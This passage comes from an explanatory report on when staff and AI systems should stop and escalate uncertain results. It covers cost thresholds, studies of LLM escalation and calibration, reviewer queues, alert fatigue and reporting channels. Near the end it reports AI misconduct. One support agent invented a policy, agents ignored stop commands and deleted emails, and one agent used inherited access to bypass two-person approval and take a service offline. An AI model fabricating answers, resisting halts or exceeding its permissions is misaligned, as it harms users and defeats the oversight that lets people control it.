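To vary how likely the model was to be right, the researchers added a hint from a simple statistical model. A hint might be that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. For each kind of hint, the researchers compared the accuracy of the predictions with the share of cases the model escalated. They then fitted a straight line and found the accuracy at which it crossed 50% escalation. Below that accuracy, the model escalates more often than not.

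The crossing can lie above 100%. Suppose a model escalates 95% of cases when its accuracy is 60%, and 65% of cases when its accuracy is 90%. The fitted line falls by one point for each point of accuracy, so it would reach 50% only at an accuracy of 105%, which is impossible. According to the line, the model would still escalate more than half of its cases if it were always right.

The last column below shows the ratio of error cost to stop cost that would make each threshold correct, found by solving the formula for that ratio.

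| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the models weren't given the costs. The danger is that a company changes its threshold without noticing when it switches models. Replacing GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini lowers the implied cost of an error from 11 times the cost of a stop to about twice. Model size doesn't predict the direction of the change, because the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one. A single number is also a rough summary of a model's behavior, since several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as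 accuracy rose.

### Calibration

Even the right threshold leads to bad decisions if the estimate of p is poorly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence doesn't match the actual share of correct results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the threshold is 96% and someone overestimates every probability by five points, they stop only when the true probability is below 91%. A result with a 92% chance of being right looks like 97% to them, so they carry on with an expected loss of eight hours, when stopping would have taken four.

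The researchers removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model without hints escalated as often as it had when its accuracy was 90%, they took 90% as its estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). The method assumes that removing the hint affects escalation only by changing the model's confidence.

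Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to its actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one Wikipedia condition, so no single correction would fix its estimates. Overconfidence also doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but also one of the two highest thresholds.

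### What happens when the model knows the costs

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
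| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In *Act or Escalate?*, stating the costs by itself improved GPT-5-mini's results by 11 points and had little or no effect on Qwen, although the paper's introduction reports that it has no effect. The results without stated costs are also a harsh baseline, because the models were scored against a cost ratio they had never seen. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen did not benefit because it also escalated less.

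Additional training worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with 1, the cost of one escalation. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the wording. It scored 100% on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

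When the researchers took the hints away, this fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. The model still applied the formula it had learned correctly, but training couldn't supply p, so it invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error costs 50 times as much as a stop, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to an escalation, which is usually correct. When an error costs only four times as much, the threshold is 75%, and the same figures lead the model to act. At that ratio, it made the lower-cost choice in only 48% to 68% of cases.

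Models do worse when they have to rely on their own confidence from the start. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten model variants exam questions on which a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, even when they were instructed to use their confidence to decide. One of them was GPT-5-mini, which had responded to stated costs in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment. This may be because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave it a hint about its accuracy and Wang and colleagues didn't, but the two tests also differed in other ways.

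Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold outside the model, by comparing each model's stated confidence with the level that the penalty required. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten variants under penalties of 10 or more, but every score stayed below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 84 points.

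Stated confidence still carries some information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in all four models tested, it helped predict when the model would abstain. But a model can skip the questions it is least sure of and still fail to skip more of them when errors matter more, so it is safer for a person or a separate program to apply the threshold, using an estimate of p that doesn't come only from the model.

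### When nobody knows the probability

The main objection to the formula is that it requires p, which is unknown when a result cannot be verified. If the analyst could show that the summary was 95% likely to be right, she would already have independent evidence about it.

Researchers have long raised a version of this objection to Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the rule "not appropriate" when a system estimates its confidence from data.

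Estimates can be too high for one kind of result and too low for another, so no single threshold suits both. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, tested separate thresholds on remote-sensing images of English farmland, which they sorted into five classes, including potatoes, carrots and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold at the same rejection rate. The researchers tuned the thresholds on their test data, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. Still, the idea applies to office work, where an AI system may be reliable at copying batch numbers and poor at naming causes.

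These criticisms show that the formula can't guarantee the decision with the smallest loss when p is a guess. It may still give a clear answer if a rough guess is enough.

### Using a range

The decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A rough range is therefore often enough. With a stopping cost of 4 hours and an error cost of 100, the threshold is 96%, and three possible ranges give these results:

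| Range for p | Cost of continuing | Cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% | 10 to 40 hours | 4 hours | Stop |
| 97% to 99% | 1 to 3 hours | 4 hours | Continue |
| 90% to 99% | 1 to 10 hours | 4 hours | The range doesn't settle it |

Given the missing record and the inconclusive maintenance log, the analyst might put the chance that the seal caused the failure anywhere between 20% and 80%. The whole range is below the 96% threshold, so she should stop. She also doesn't need to know exactly how many hours an error would lose. Even at 80%, stopping is better if a mistake would lose more than 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 hours, and a wrong decision on a batch of medicine will lose far more than that.

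When the range includes the threshold, she can first try a quick check that might narrow the range. If there isn't one, she can compare the most time she could lose by stopping and by continuing. With a range of 90% to 99%, an unnecessary stop wastes at most three hours and wrongly continuing wastes at most six, so stopping is the safer choice. The formula gives the same answer for the middle of the range, 94.5%.

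Whether to stop can also depend on the reviewer's reliability. If p is between 94.3% and 96%, stopping is worthwhile with a perfect reviewer but not with one who misses 30% of errors, so a better estimate of p within that range wouldn't help decide whether to stop.

A range is still a judgment, and someone who wants to finish can start it at 97%. Writing down the range and the reasons for it before working out the threshold helps prevent this.

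### Using measured error rates

A company can replace some of this judgment with data by checking a sample of past results. Suppose it checks 200 summaries and finds 10 wrong, which suggests that 95% are right. With a sample of that size, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 91% to 97%, a range that includes the 96% threshold.

Higher thresholds require much larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of results are wrong, the company would have to check 74 results and find no errors. To show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, it would need about 3,000 results without an error.

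A more serious problem is that the company can measure accuracy only on results that someone was able to check, and results that can't be checked may be wrong more often. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and 40% of the wrong ones cite a record that nobody can find. Suppose 2% of the right ones do too, perhaps because of access restrictions. Then 20 wrong summaries and 19 right ones cite a missing record. The analyst's summary is 95% likely to be right before she searches for the record, but only 49% likely once she fails to find it.

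The relevant figure for her case is therefore the accuracy of summaries with a missing record, not the general figure. The company can learn it only by following up the cases in which someone stopped and noting how they ended. It has to start this work again when it changes models, because error rates can differ even between models in the same family.

### Rules that don't need a probability

The formula requires the cost of an error and the cost of a stop to be in the same unit, but many people would refuse to measure a patient's injury in hours of a reviewer's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, discuss two alternatives that avoid this comparison. One sets a maximum error rate for the accepted results and accepts as many as that limit allows. The other sets a minimum share of results to accept and minimizes the error rate.

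Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as the cost formula, which is to accept a result if its risk is below some cut-off, so both still depend on p. A maximum error rate also limits the average risk across results, not the risk of each one. If half the results have a 1% risk and the other half a 3% risk, the set meets a 2% limit even though half the results exceed it.

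When an error could cause severe or irreversible harm, a categorical rule is more practical. It requires a stop whenever an observable condition occurs, no matter how likely the result is to be right. The factory's stop point for unopened records is one such rule. Software can follow a similar rule by returning no answer, as with the "undecided" flag in draft European rules for drug manufacturing.

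The formula itself supports this approach. If an error loses the equivalent of 40,000 hours and a stop takes four, the threshold is 99.99%. Showing that a type of summary is that reliable would take about 30,000 checked examples without an error, which few companies will ever have. Almost any honest estimate of p would fall below the threshold, so estimating p mainly gives people a chance to talk themselves into carrying on.

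Categorical rules ignore the harm that stopping can cause, which can also be severe. If the batch is the last supply of a medicine that patients need this week, holding it could harm them too. The rule can't resolve that conflict, but it ensures that someone with authority considers both risks. A company that declares every error severe will also overload its reviewers, so the rule's conditions should be narrow.

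A categorical stop doesn't make the reviewer more reliable. If the duty manager misses 30% of errors, sending them every case still lets 30% of errors through. The rule should therefore require evidence, such as a mechanic's inspection of the seal, as well as approval.

By the same formula, the missing record wouldn't justify a stop in the internal discussion of recurring faults. Suppose a wrong cause would waste six hours of colleagues' time and a stop would still take four. The threshold is then 33%. At 49%, passing the summary on would waste about three hours on average, less than the four a stop would take.

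## How many stops the reviewers can handle

The threshold formula applies to one result at a time and assumes that a stop takes the same time however many other people stop. That assumption is reasonable while few people stop. When a whole department follows the same rule, its questions go to the same few reviewers, who have less time for each one and take longer to reply. A rule that is right for each result can then produce more stops than the reviewers can examine properly.

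### False stops

Suppose a department produces 1,000 AI-assisted results a month and 2% of them are wrong. An automatic check flags 90% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones, and staff stop on everything it flags. The check catches 18 of the 20 wrong results, but it also flags 98 of the 980 right ones. Staff therefore stop 116 times a month, and 18 of those stops (15.5%) are justified.

Each of these stops is correct by the formula. A flagged result is 84.5% likely to be right, so if an error wastes 100 hours, continuing loses 15.5 hours on average and stopping takes four. But if each question takes an hour of the reviewer's time, the department needs 116 reviewer hours a month, and 98 of them go to correct results.

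A less sensitive check would cut the number of stops by more than half. The totals in the last row assume that the reviewer catches every flagged error.

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results flagged | 90% | 80% |
| Right results flagged | 10% | 3% |
| Stops a month | 116 | about 45 |
| Justified stops | 18 (15.5%) | 16 (35%) |
| Escaped errors | 2 | 4 |
| Total cost in hours | 664 | about 580 |

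The second check is cheaper here even though it misses twice as many errors. If an error costs more than about 35 times as much as a stop, the first check is cheaper. The department should therefore keep the first check for decisions on batches of medicine and find more reviewing time.

However, the reviewer may be less careful with 116 questions than with 45. If the longer list leads the reviewer to approve three of the 18 flagged errors, the department uses five wrong results a month, one more than with the less sensitive check.

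When the AI system is more accurate, a larger share of the stops are false. If only 0.2% of results are wrong, the first check still causes about 102 stops a month, and fewer than 2% of them are justified. Computer security has had this problem for decades, because real attacks are rare among the events that software monitors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

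### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that up to 85–99% of intensive care alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a study of a children's hospital in which fewer than 1% of alarms required action and nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond.

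Clinicians also dismiss many drug safety warnings. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Overriding a useless warning isn't a mistake, so these figures don't measure harm. But the paper adds that when warnings are frequent and of poor quality, people may also dismiss important ones.

People who receive more alerts seem to dismiss a larger share of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a literature review, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and had higher override rates than those who received fewer than 10. The study compared nurses at a single point in time and relied partly on their own reports, so it can't show that the alerts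 caused these differences.

It is also unclear how quickly false alarms change behaviour. Some researchers who observed nurses found slower responses after two hours with many false alarms. Others found no such link, but saw responses slow as the shift went on.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tests two common explanations for alert fatigue, that people have too much to process and that they grow used to seeing the same alert. An overloaded reviewer needs fewer questions or a second person to share them, while a reviewer who has seen the same warning 50 times needs someone to fix its cause.

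A lack of complaints doesn't mean alerts are working. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants felt little fatigue from poor alerts because they no longer relied on them.

Reviewers may pay more attention to a colleague's question than to a hospital monitor's alarm, because the question explains the problem and someone is waiting for a reply. Stops from an automatic check are more like the alarms, especially if each one reaches the reviewer as the same standard message.

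### Waiting for an answer

If one reviewer answers an average of 10 questions a day, the wait for an answer depends heavily on how close the number of questions arriving each day is to 10.

| Questions arriving per day | Mean time to an answer | Questions open on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |

The mean wait for an answer, in days, is 1 ÷ (questions answered per day − questions arriving per day). If reviewers answer 10 questions a day and 8 arrive, the mean wait is 1 ÷ 2, or half a day. If 9.5 arrive, which is less than a fifth more, the mean wait is two days, four times as long. If 10 or more arrive, the queue keeps growing.

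This is the simplest standard queueing model. It assumes that questions arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that answering times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. It also assumes that a single reviewer takes questions in the order they arrive, that nobody withdraws a question, and that the queue has been running long enough to settle. At 9.5 arrivals a day, settling would take months, so a real queue could be far from its average in any given week.

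The delays come from variation in when questions arrive and how long they take to answer. The reviewer has free time when few questions arrive but can't save it for a busy afternoon. If every answer took the same time, the mean wait for an answer at 9.5 arrivals a day would fall from two days to about one. With answer times still varying, adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the same queue would cut the mean from two days to about an hour, assuming an eight-hour day.

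The person who sends a question doesn't see most of the delay it causes. One extra question every ten days raises arrivals from 9.5 to 9.6 a day, and the average number of open questions from 19 to 24. Longer waits raise the stopping cost in the threshold formula, so whether one analyst should stop depends partly on how often her colleagues do.

The choice of check also affects the queue. With 1,600 results in a month of 20 working days, the first check sends the reviewer about 9.3 questions a day, and an answer takes about 1.4 days on average. The second sends 3.6 a day, and an answer takes a little over an hour on average.

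### When to ask and when to keep searching

Staff can shorten the queue by finding some answers themselves, but searching takes time and may fail. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice for several AI agents that share one person. Each agent's task lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

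Each failed search makes it more likely that the information isn't in the records at all. Let p be the initial probability that it is there, α the probability that one search finds it if it is, and k the number of searches that have failed. Then:

**Chance that the next search succeeds = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]**

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chances are:

| Failed searches so far | Chance the information is in the records | Chance the next search succeeds |
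|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

After one failure, for example, the calculation is 0.15 ÷ 0.70 = 0.21. The formula assumes that every search has a fresh chance of finding the information, so it doesn't apply when someone types the same record number again.

The number of failed searches an agent should accept before asking a person depends on the cost of interrupting them. Wang, Liu and Wang work through a case with these probabilities in which the agent has nothing else to do and the person is available half the time. Each search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. If sending a question costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If sending a question costs 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

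An agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask early, because it can do that work while the person answers, whereas a search would delay it. An agent with no other work loses time while it waits, so it makes sense to try a promising search first. In one example from Wang, Liu and Wang, adding a single unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking early is still the better policy. The number of questions someone asks is therefore a poor measure of how well they use a reviewer's time. If the analyst still has the batch history to write, she should send her question before she starts writing.

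The reviewer then has to decide which question to answer first. The right choice depends on what else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that, for this reason, no rule that scores each question separately, by its urgency for example, and picks the highest score always gives the best order.

The example has three tasks. Task A is the most urgent, and there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B is less urgent, with a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it. When only A and B are waiting, answering A first is slightly better, with an expected cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135. When C is also waiting, answering B first is better, at 7.360 compared with 7.650, because A's answer will probably turn up in the records while the person deals with B, leaving the person free for C.

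The researchers' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. They tested it against common rules for when to ask, using 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. Its average cost was 18.2% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 28.7% lower than searching once and then asking, and 30.6% lower than asking in random order. Always asking exceeded the lowest possible cost by only 6.3% when the person was always available, but by 60.1% when the person was available a quarter of the time.

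Little of this saving came from coordinating the tasks. A simpler policy that weighed searching against asking for each task separately cost only about 1% more than the full method on average. But with 48 tasks, the full method cost 12.1% less than the simpler one. A small team can therefore get most of the benefit if each member decides sensibly when to search and when to ask, but a large team also needs someone to manage the queue.

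The model assumes that the person's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct. But a reviewer with a long queue may give worse answers, in which case each extra question would do more harm than the model suggests. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that systems should consider the reviewer's current load when they route AI reasoning for review, because assuming that reviewers never tire gives false reassurance.

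### When help arrives late

A field experiment at Alibaba shows what can happen when an AI system hands over work at different points. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, the company's online marketplace, in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries by chat, while they answered the other enquiries themselves. The remaining 345 handled every chat without the agent.

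Software transferred a chat to a worker when it detected that the customer was frustrated or had a problem beyond the AI agent's abilities. Workers could also take over a chat on their own judgment. Of the 11,069 AI-handled chats in the analysis, 65% ended up with a worker.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues matched each of these chats with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. The table shows the differences. The researchers analysed the logarithms of the durations, and the table gives those results as percentages.

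| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software transferred a technical problem | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software transferred a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
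| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

When the problem was technical, the workers made up for the agent's limits, but the chats took longer. They did not manage to do so with frustrated customers, whose ratings were almost a full point lower and who more often had to contact the company again. The software usually transferred these chats only after the frustration had built up.

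The workers also sent fewer messages after these late transfers, averaging 8.9 compared with 10.0 after a technical transfer, and were less active in asking questions and proposing solutions. Their empathy scores were about the same. The researchers suggest that the workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation.

Lateness may not explain the whole difference. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI system, but not chats to the types of transfer. The matching accounted for the customer's mood in the first message, but not for what happened afterwards. Customers transferred for frustration had already become unhappy, and some might have become unhappy even if a person had handled their chat. Customers also rated only 17% of chats.

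The randomised comparison gives firmer evidence about the system as a whole. For standard enquiries that the agent could take, chats were about 15% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points. For enquiries that workers still handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09 points and workers switched away from the chats less often. Giving the agent routine work seems to have left workers more attention for the other enquiries.

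The 65% figure is one of the few published escalation rates from a working system, but it isn't a target for other systems. It comes from a 2024 AI system and covers only chats that the company considered suitable for the AI. The rate also doesn't show whether the right cases reached a person. Chats that nobody took over had much lower ratings than the matched chats, though the customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

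### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly lines can handle frequent calls to stop because most lead to only a short stop or none. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button. According to Toyota's description, reproduced in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), this lights a numbered lamp that shows the supervisor where to go. The line stops only when it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which workers complete one full job.

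The supervisor or team leader has until then to help, which Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), drawing on Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, puts at 5 to 30 seconds. If the leader and the worker fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise the line stops between jobs, so nobody else has to break off halfway through a step. Small stocks of unfinished cars between sections of the line, totaling no more than about 10 minutes of work, keep the other sections going for a while.

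Most cord pulls don't stop the line, according to Lean Blog, which gives no percentage. The published figures are for pulls, not stops, and they disagree. A BBC report quoted by Lean Blog (2007) gave a figure of 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Gemba Academy cites the plant's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 a day, or 2.5 per vehicle, and says it doesn't know how often the lines stop. Even the lower figure implies that workers call for help very often. At a new Ford plant in Michigan, workers pulled the cord twice a week, which the BBC attributed to mistrust between workers and managers.

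The cord depends on having someone nearby with time to respond. Toyota keeps its team leaders' workload well below capacity. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce such a system until they have this support, because otherwise the calls overwhelm the few people who can help. Lean Blog describes a hospital where "stop the line" calls went to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes switched to voicemail.

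Office work can follow the same timing, but answers will usually take longer. The analyst can ask for help as soon as she sees the problem and continue until the batch decision needs the cause. If she still has no answer by then, the decision waits. A team leader can often see a badly fitted part at a glance, but finding a missing record may take an hour, so a 30-second response would rarely settle the analyst's question.

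### Ways to keep the queue manageable

Reviewers can deal with many questions faster in batches. One doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because keeping track of them took so much attention. If 12 summaries cite records that nobody can find, the archivist needs one message listing all 12. Fixed sessions also reduce interruptions, but delay answers. If the reviewer answers questions twice a day at equal intervals, a question waits a quarter of a day on average. Urgent questions need a way to reach the reviewer between sessions.

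Every question should also have a time limit and a default action if no one answers in time. For an irreversible decision, the default should be to stop, as on the Toyota line. If questions often exceed the limit, the process needs a backup reviewer or fewer questions, because a time limit doesn't give reviewers more time.

While they wait, people may do better to stay on the same task than to switch to other work. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day. Those who turned to something else while an agent was running often lost their focus and stayed away longer than they intended. They were waiting only minutes for software, so the finding may not apply to someone waiting days for a colleague. The sender should also withdraw a question as soon as the answer turns up, which requires a list that both people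 can see.

In tiered review, a colleague looks at each stop first and passes on only those that need the reviewer's knowledge or authority. Suppose the colleague spends ten minutes on each of the 116 stops and clears 70% of the 98 false ones. The reviewer then gets about 47 questions instead of 116, almost as few as with the less sensitive check, and two errors escape instead of the four that escape with that check. The colleague spends about 19 hours and saves the reviewer 69. If the colleague also wrongly clears 10% of the real errors, about two more escape and almost all of the accuracy advantage is lost. The colleague should therefore clear a stop only for a reason that others can check, such as having found the record. Hospitals have tried tiered alerts, but the evidence in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* comes from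 single-site studies and shows mainly that the method is feasible.

A company can also adjust its escalation threshold to the reviewers' workload. Wang, Liu and Wang mention OpenTable's customer-service agents, which follow escalation rules that the company can change when staff are short. Adjusting the rules keeps the queue stable but lets riskier results through on busy days. Categorical stops should therefore apply regardless of how many reviewers are available, and only the threshold for other questions should vary.

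If the categorical stops alone fill the queue, the remaining options are to add reviewers or produce fewer AI-assisted results. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates software teams with a similar limit, where developers can run only as many supervised agents as they have hours to monitor. He searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios. Bugs that reached users were still the largest cost, even though the best teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. This finding depends on his assumptions about what bugs cost, but it is a reason to slow down new results before cutting the checks on them.

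## Choosing the channel and writing the report

The analyst has decided to stop, and someone else has to act before her shift ends. If she chooses the wrong channel, she could run out of time. The archivist could find the record but can't keep a batch in the warehouse, and the AI tool's supplier can do neither.

### Where each question goes

| What has come up | Who should receive it | In the batch case |
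|---|---|---|
| A context question | Whoever set the task or holds the missing fact | The person who ordered the investigation says whether "related" means the same product or the same machine |
| An unresolved limitation | The owner of the method, with a subject expert | The person responsible for how the factory investigates deviations, with an engineer who knows the mixer |
| A result that already feeds a safety, patient or product decision | Someone with authority to impose a hold | The quality unit's duty manager |
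| A suspected fault in the AI tool | The system owner, who is responsible for the tool inside the company, and the supplier | The system owner warns other users, and the supplier looks for the cause |
| Pressure to ignore a stop | Someone outside the line of command | If the production manager tells her to name the seal anyway, the head of quality or a confidential reporting line |

The missing record fits three of these rows because it is an unresolved limitation, feeds a decision on a batch of medicine, and may point to a fault in the tool. The first message goes to the person who can impose a hold, because a hold prevents harm while everyone else works. The engineer and the system owner then get separate messages with their own questions. If all three received the same message, each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with it.

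Questions about context should usually go to a peer rather than to someone more senior. A senior manager who didn't set the task may not know what "related" was supposed to mean, and would then either guess or forward the question.

Reports of pressure have to bypass the usual recipient, who may be the one applying it. Pressure can be as mild as a remark like "everyone knows about that seal." The company should publish a separate reporting route in advance and let staff use it without asking their manager. The report only needs to state who asked for what and when. The stop stays in place in the meantime. Any notice the company owes a regulator is a separate duty.

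### What makes a channel work

A channel is usable if the recipient can answer the question, has the authority both to hold the work and to release it, isn't responsible for meeting the deadline, replies within a stated time, and has a deputy.

The recipient of a report may appear to be a person but actually be an AI agent. When customers of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, asked its support service about a login fault, they got a reply from "Sam", an AI agent that attributed the fault to a company policy that did not exist. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly reported incidents, describes the case. Anyone who reports a fault to a supplier should therefore ask for a named person to confirm the answer.

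Whoever has the power to hold a result also needs a way to stop whatever might do harm. In 42 of the 695 incidents, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the system, override it or hand over to a person, but did not regain control. In 25 of these, the system was doing little on its own, and the most common failure was a chatbot carrying on after a user objected. In one of the others, an agent kept deleting a Meta director's email while she sent it stop commands from her phone. It had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. The incidents come from press reports and public databases, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

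Wang and colleagues observe that people directed these agents through one interface and could halt them only through another. A factory can make the same mistake without AI if someone emails the warehouse a request not to ship a batch, instead of putting the batch on hold with a status in the stock system that blocks the shipment.

The right to release a held batch needs similar protection. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. With that access, it bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Similarly, an AI agent working under the duty manager's login may be able to release the batch he is holding. The stock system should block releases by any agent, whatever login it uses.

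The threshold formula shows why the recipient shouldn't own the deadline. If stopping takes 4 hours and an error wastes 100, work should stop when the result is less than 96% likely to be right. But a production manager who bears the whole delay and only a tenth of the loss from an error has a threshold of 1 − 4/10, or 60%, so he can in good faith approve a result that is 70% likely to be right. A reviewer who is blamed for errors but never feels a delay has the opposite bias and a reason to hold every result. The recipient should answer for both errors and delays, and the deadline's owner should tell them how much a delay would lose.

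The stated reply time has to leave time to act on the reply. If the batch decision is due at 18:00 and a mechanic needs an hour's notice, an answer at 17:55 is too late.

Naming a deputy helps more than choosing a faster recipient. If the duty manager answers within the hour 80% of the time, one question in five goes unanswered in that hour. Adding a deputy who is also available 80% of the time, independently of the manager, reduces this to one in 25. The improvement disappears if both are unavailable at the same times, for example because they attend the same meeting every afternoon. The deputy also needs the same authority as the manager to hold and release results, because otherwise they can only pass the question on.

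### When nobody answers

Even a good channel sometimes gets no reply. The default is then either to keep the work on hold or to let it proceed with a label stating what is unverified.

A missing reply carries no information about whether the result is right, so the estimate of p stays where it was. The costs have changed, however, because only the cost of waiting longer still counts. A label can also lower the expected loss, because a reader who knows which part is unverified may catch the error. Proceeding is then cheaper if:

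**Cost of waiting longer > (1 − p) × error cost × share of errors the label won't prevent**

Suppose a result is 95% likely to be right, an error would lose 100 hours, and a label would let readers catch half the errors. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.05 × 100 × 0.5, or 2.5 hours. If waiting another day would lose four hours, the work should go ahead with its label. Now suppose the next step is irreversible, such as shipping tablets, and an error would lose 1,000 hours. Labeling the document prevents none of that loss once the tablets have shipped. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 hours, so the work should stay held.

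Some companies might prefer to hold everything until someone replies, a simple rule that keeps silence from counting as approval. But it lets one absent reviewer block a whole department, and staff who have waited two days over a trivial point may not ask next time. Letting work proceed by default has a worse flaw, because every slow reply becomes an approval, and someone who wants to avoid review can send the question on Friday evening, when a prompt reply is unlikely.

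The company should set the default for each type of decision in advance, and the sender shouldn't be able to change it. An unanswered question should go to the deputy before any default applies.

| Stakes | Default when neither the recipient nor the deputy answers |
|---|---|
| The next step is irreversible or could injure someone | The work stays held, and the question moves up a level |
| An error is reversible but expensive to repair | The work stays held for a stated time, then proceeds with a label if readers can still correct it |
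| An error is cheap to correct | The work proceeds with a label, and the sender passes on the answer when it arrives |
| Holding and proceeding could both do serious harm | No automatic default; someone on call has to decide |

The final row covers cases such as the last supply of a medicine. Someone setting a default months earlier can't weigh the harm to patients who would go without the medicine against the harm to those who might receive a bad tablet.

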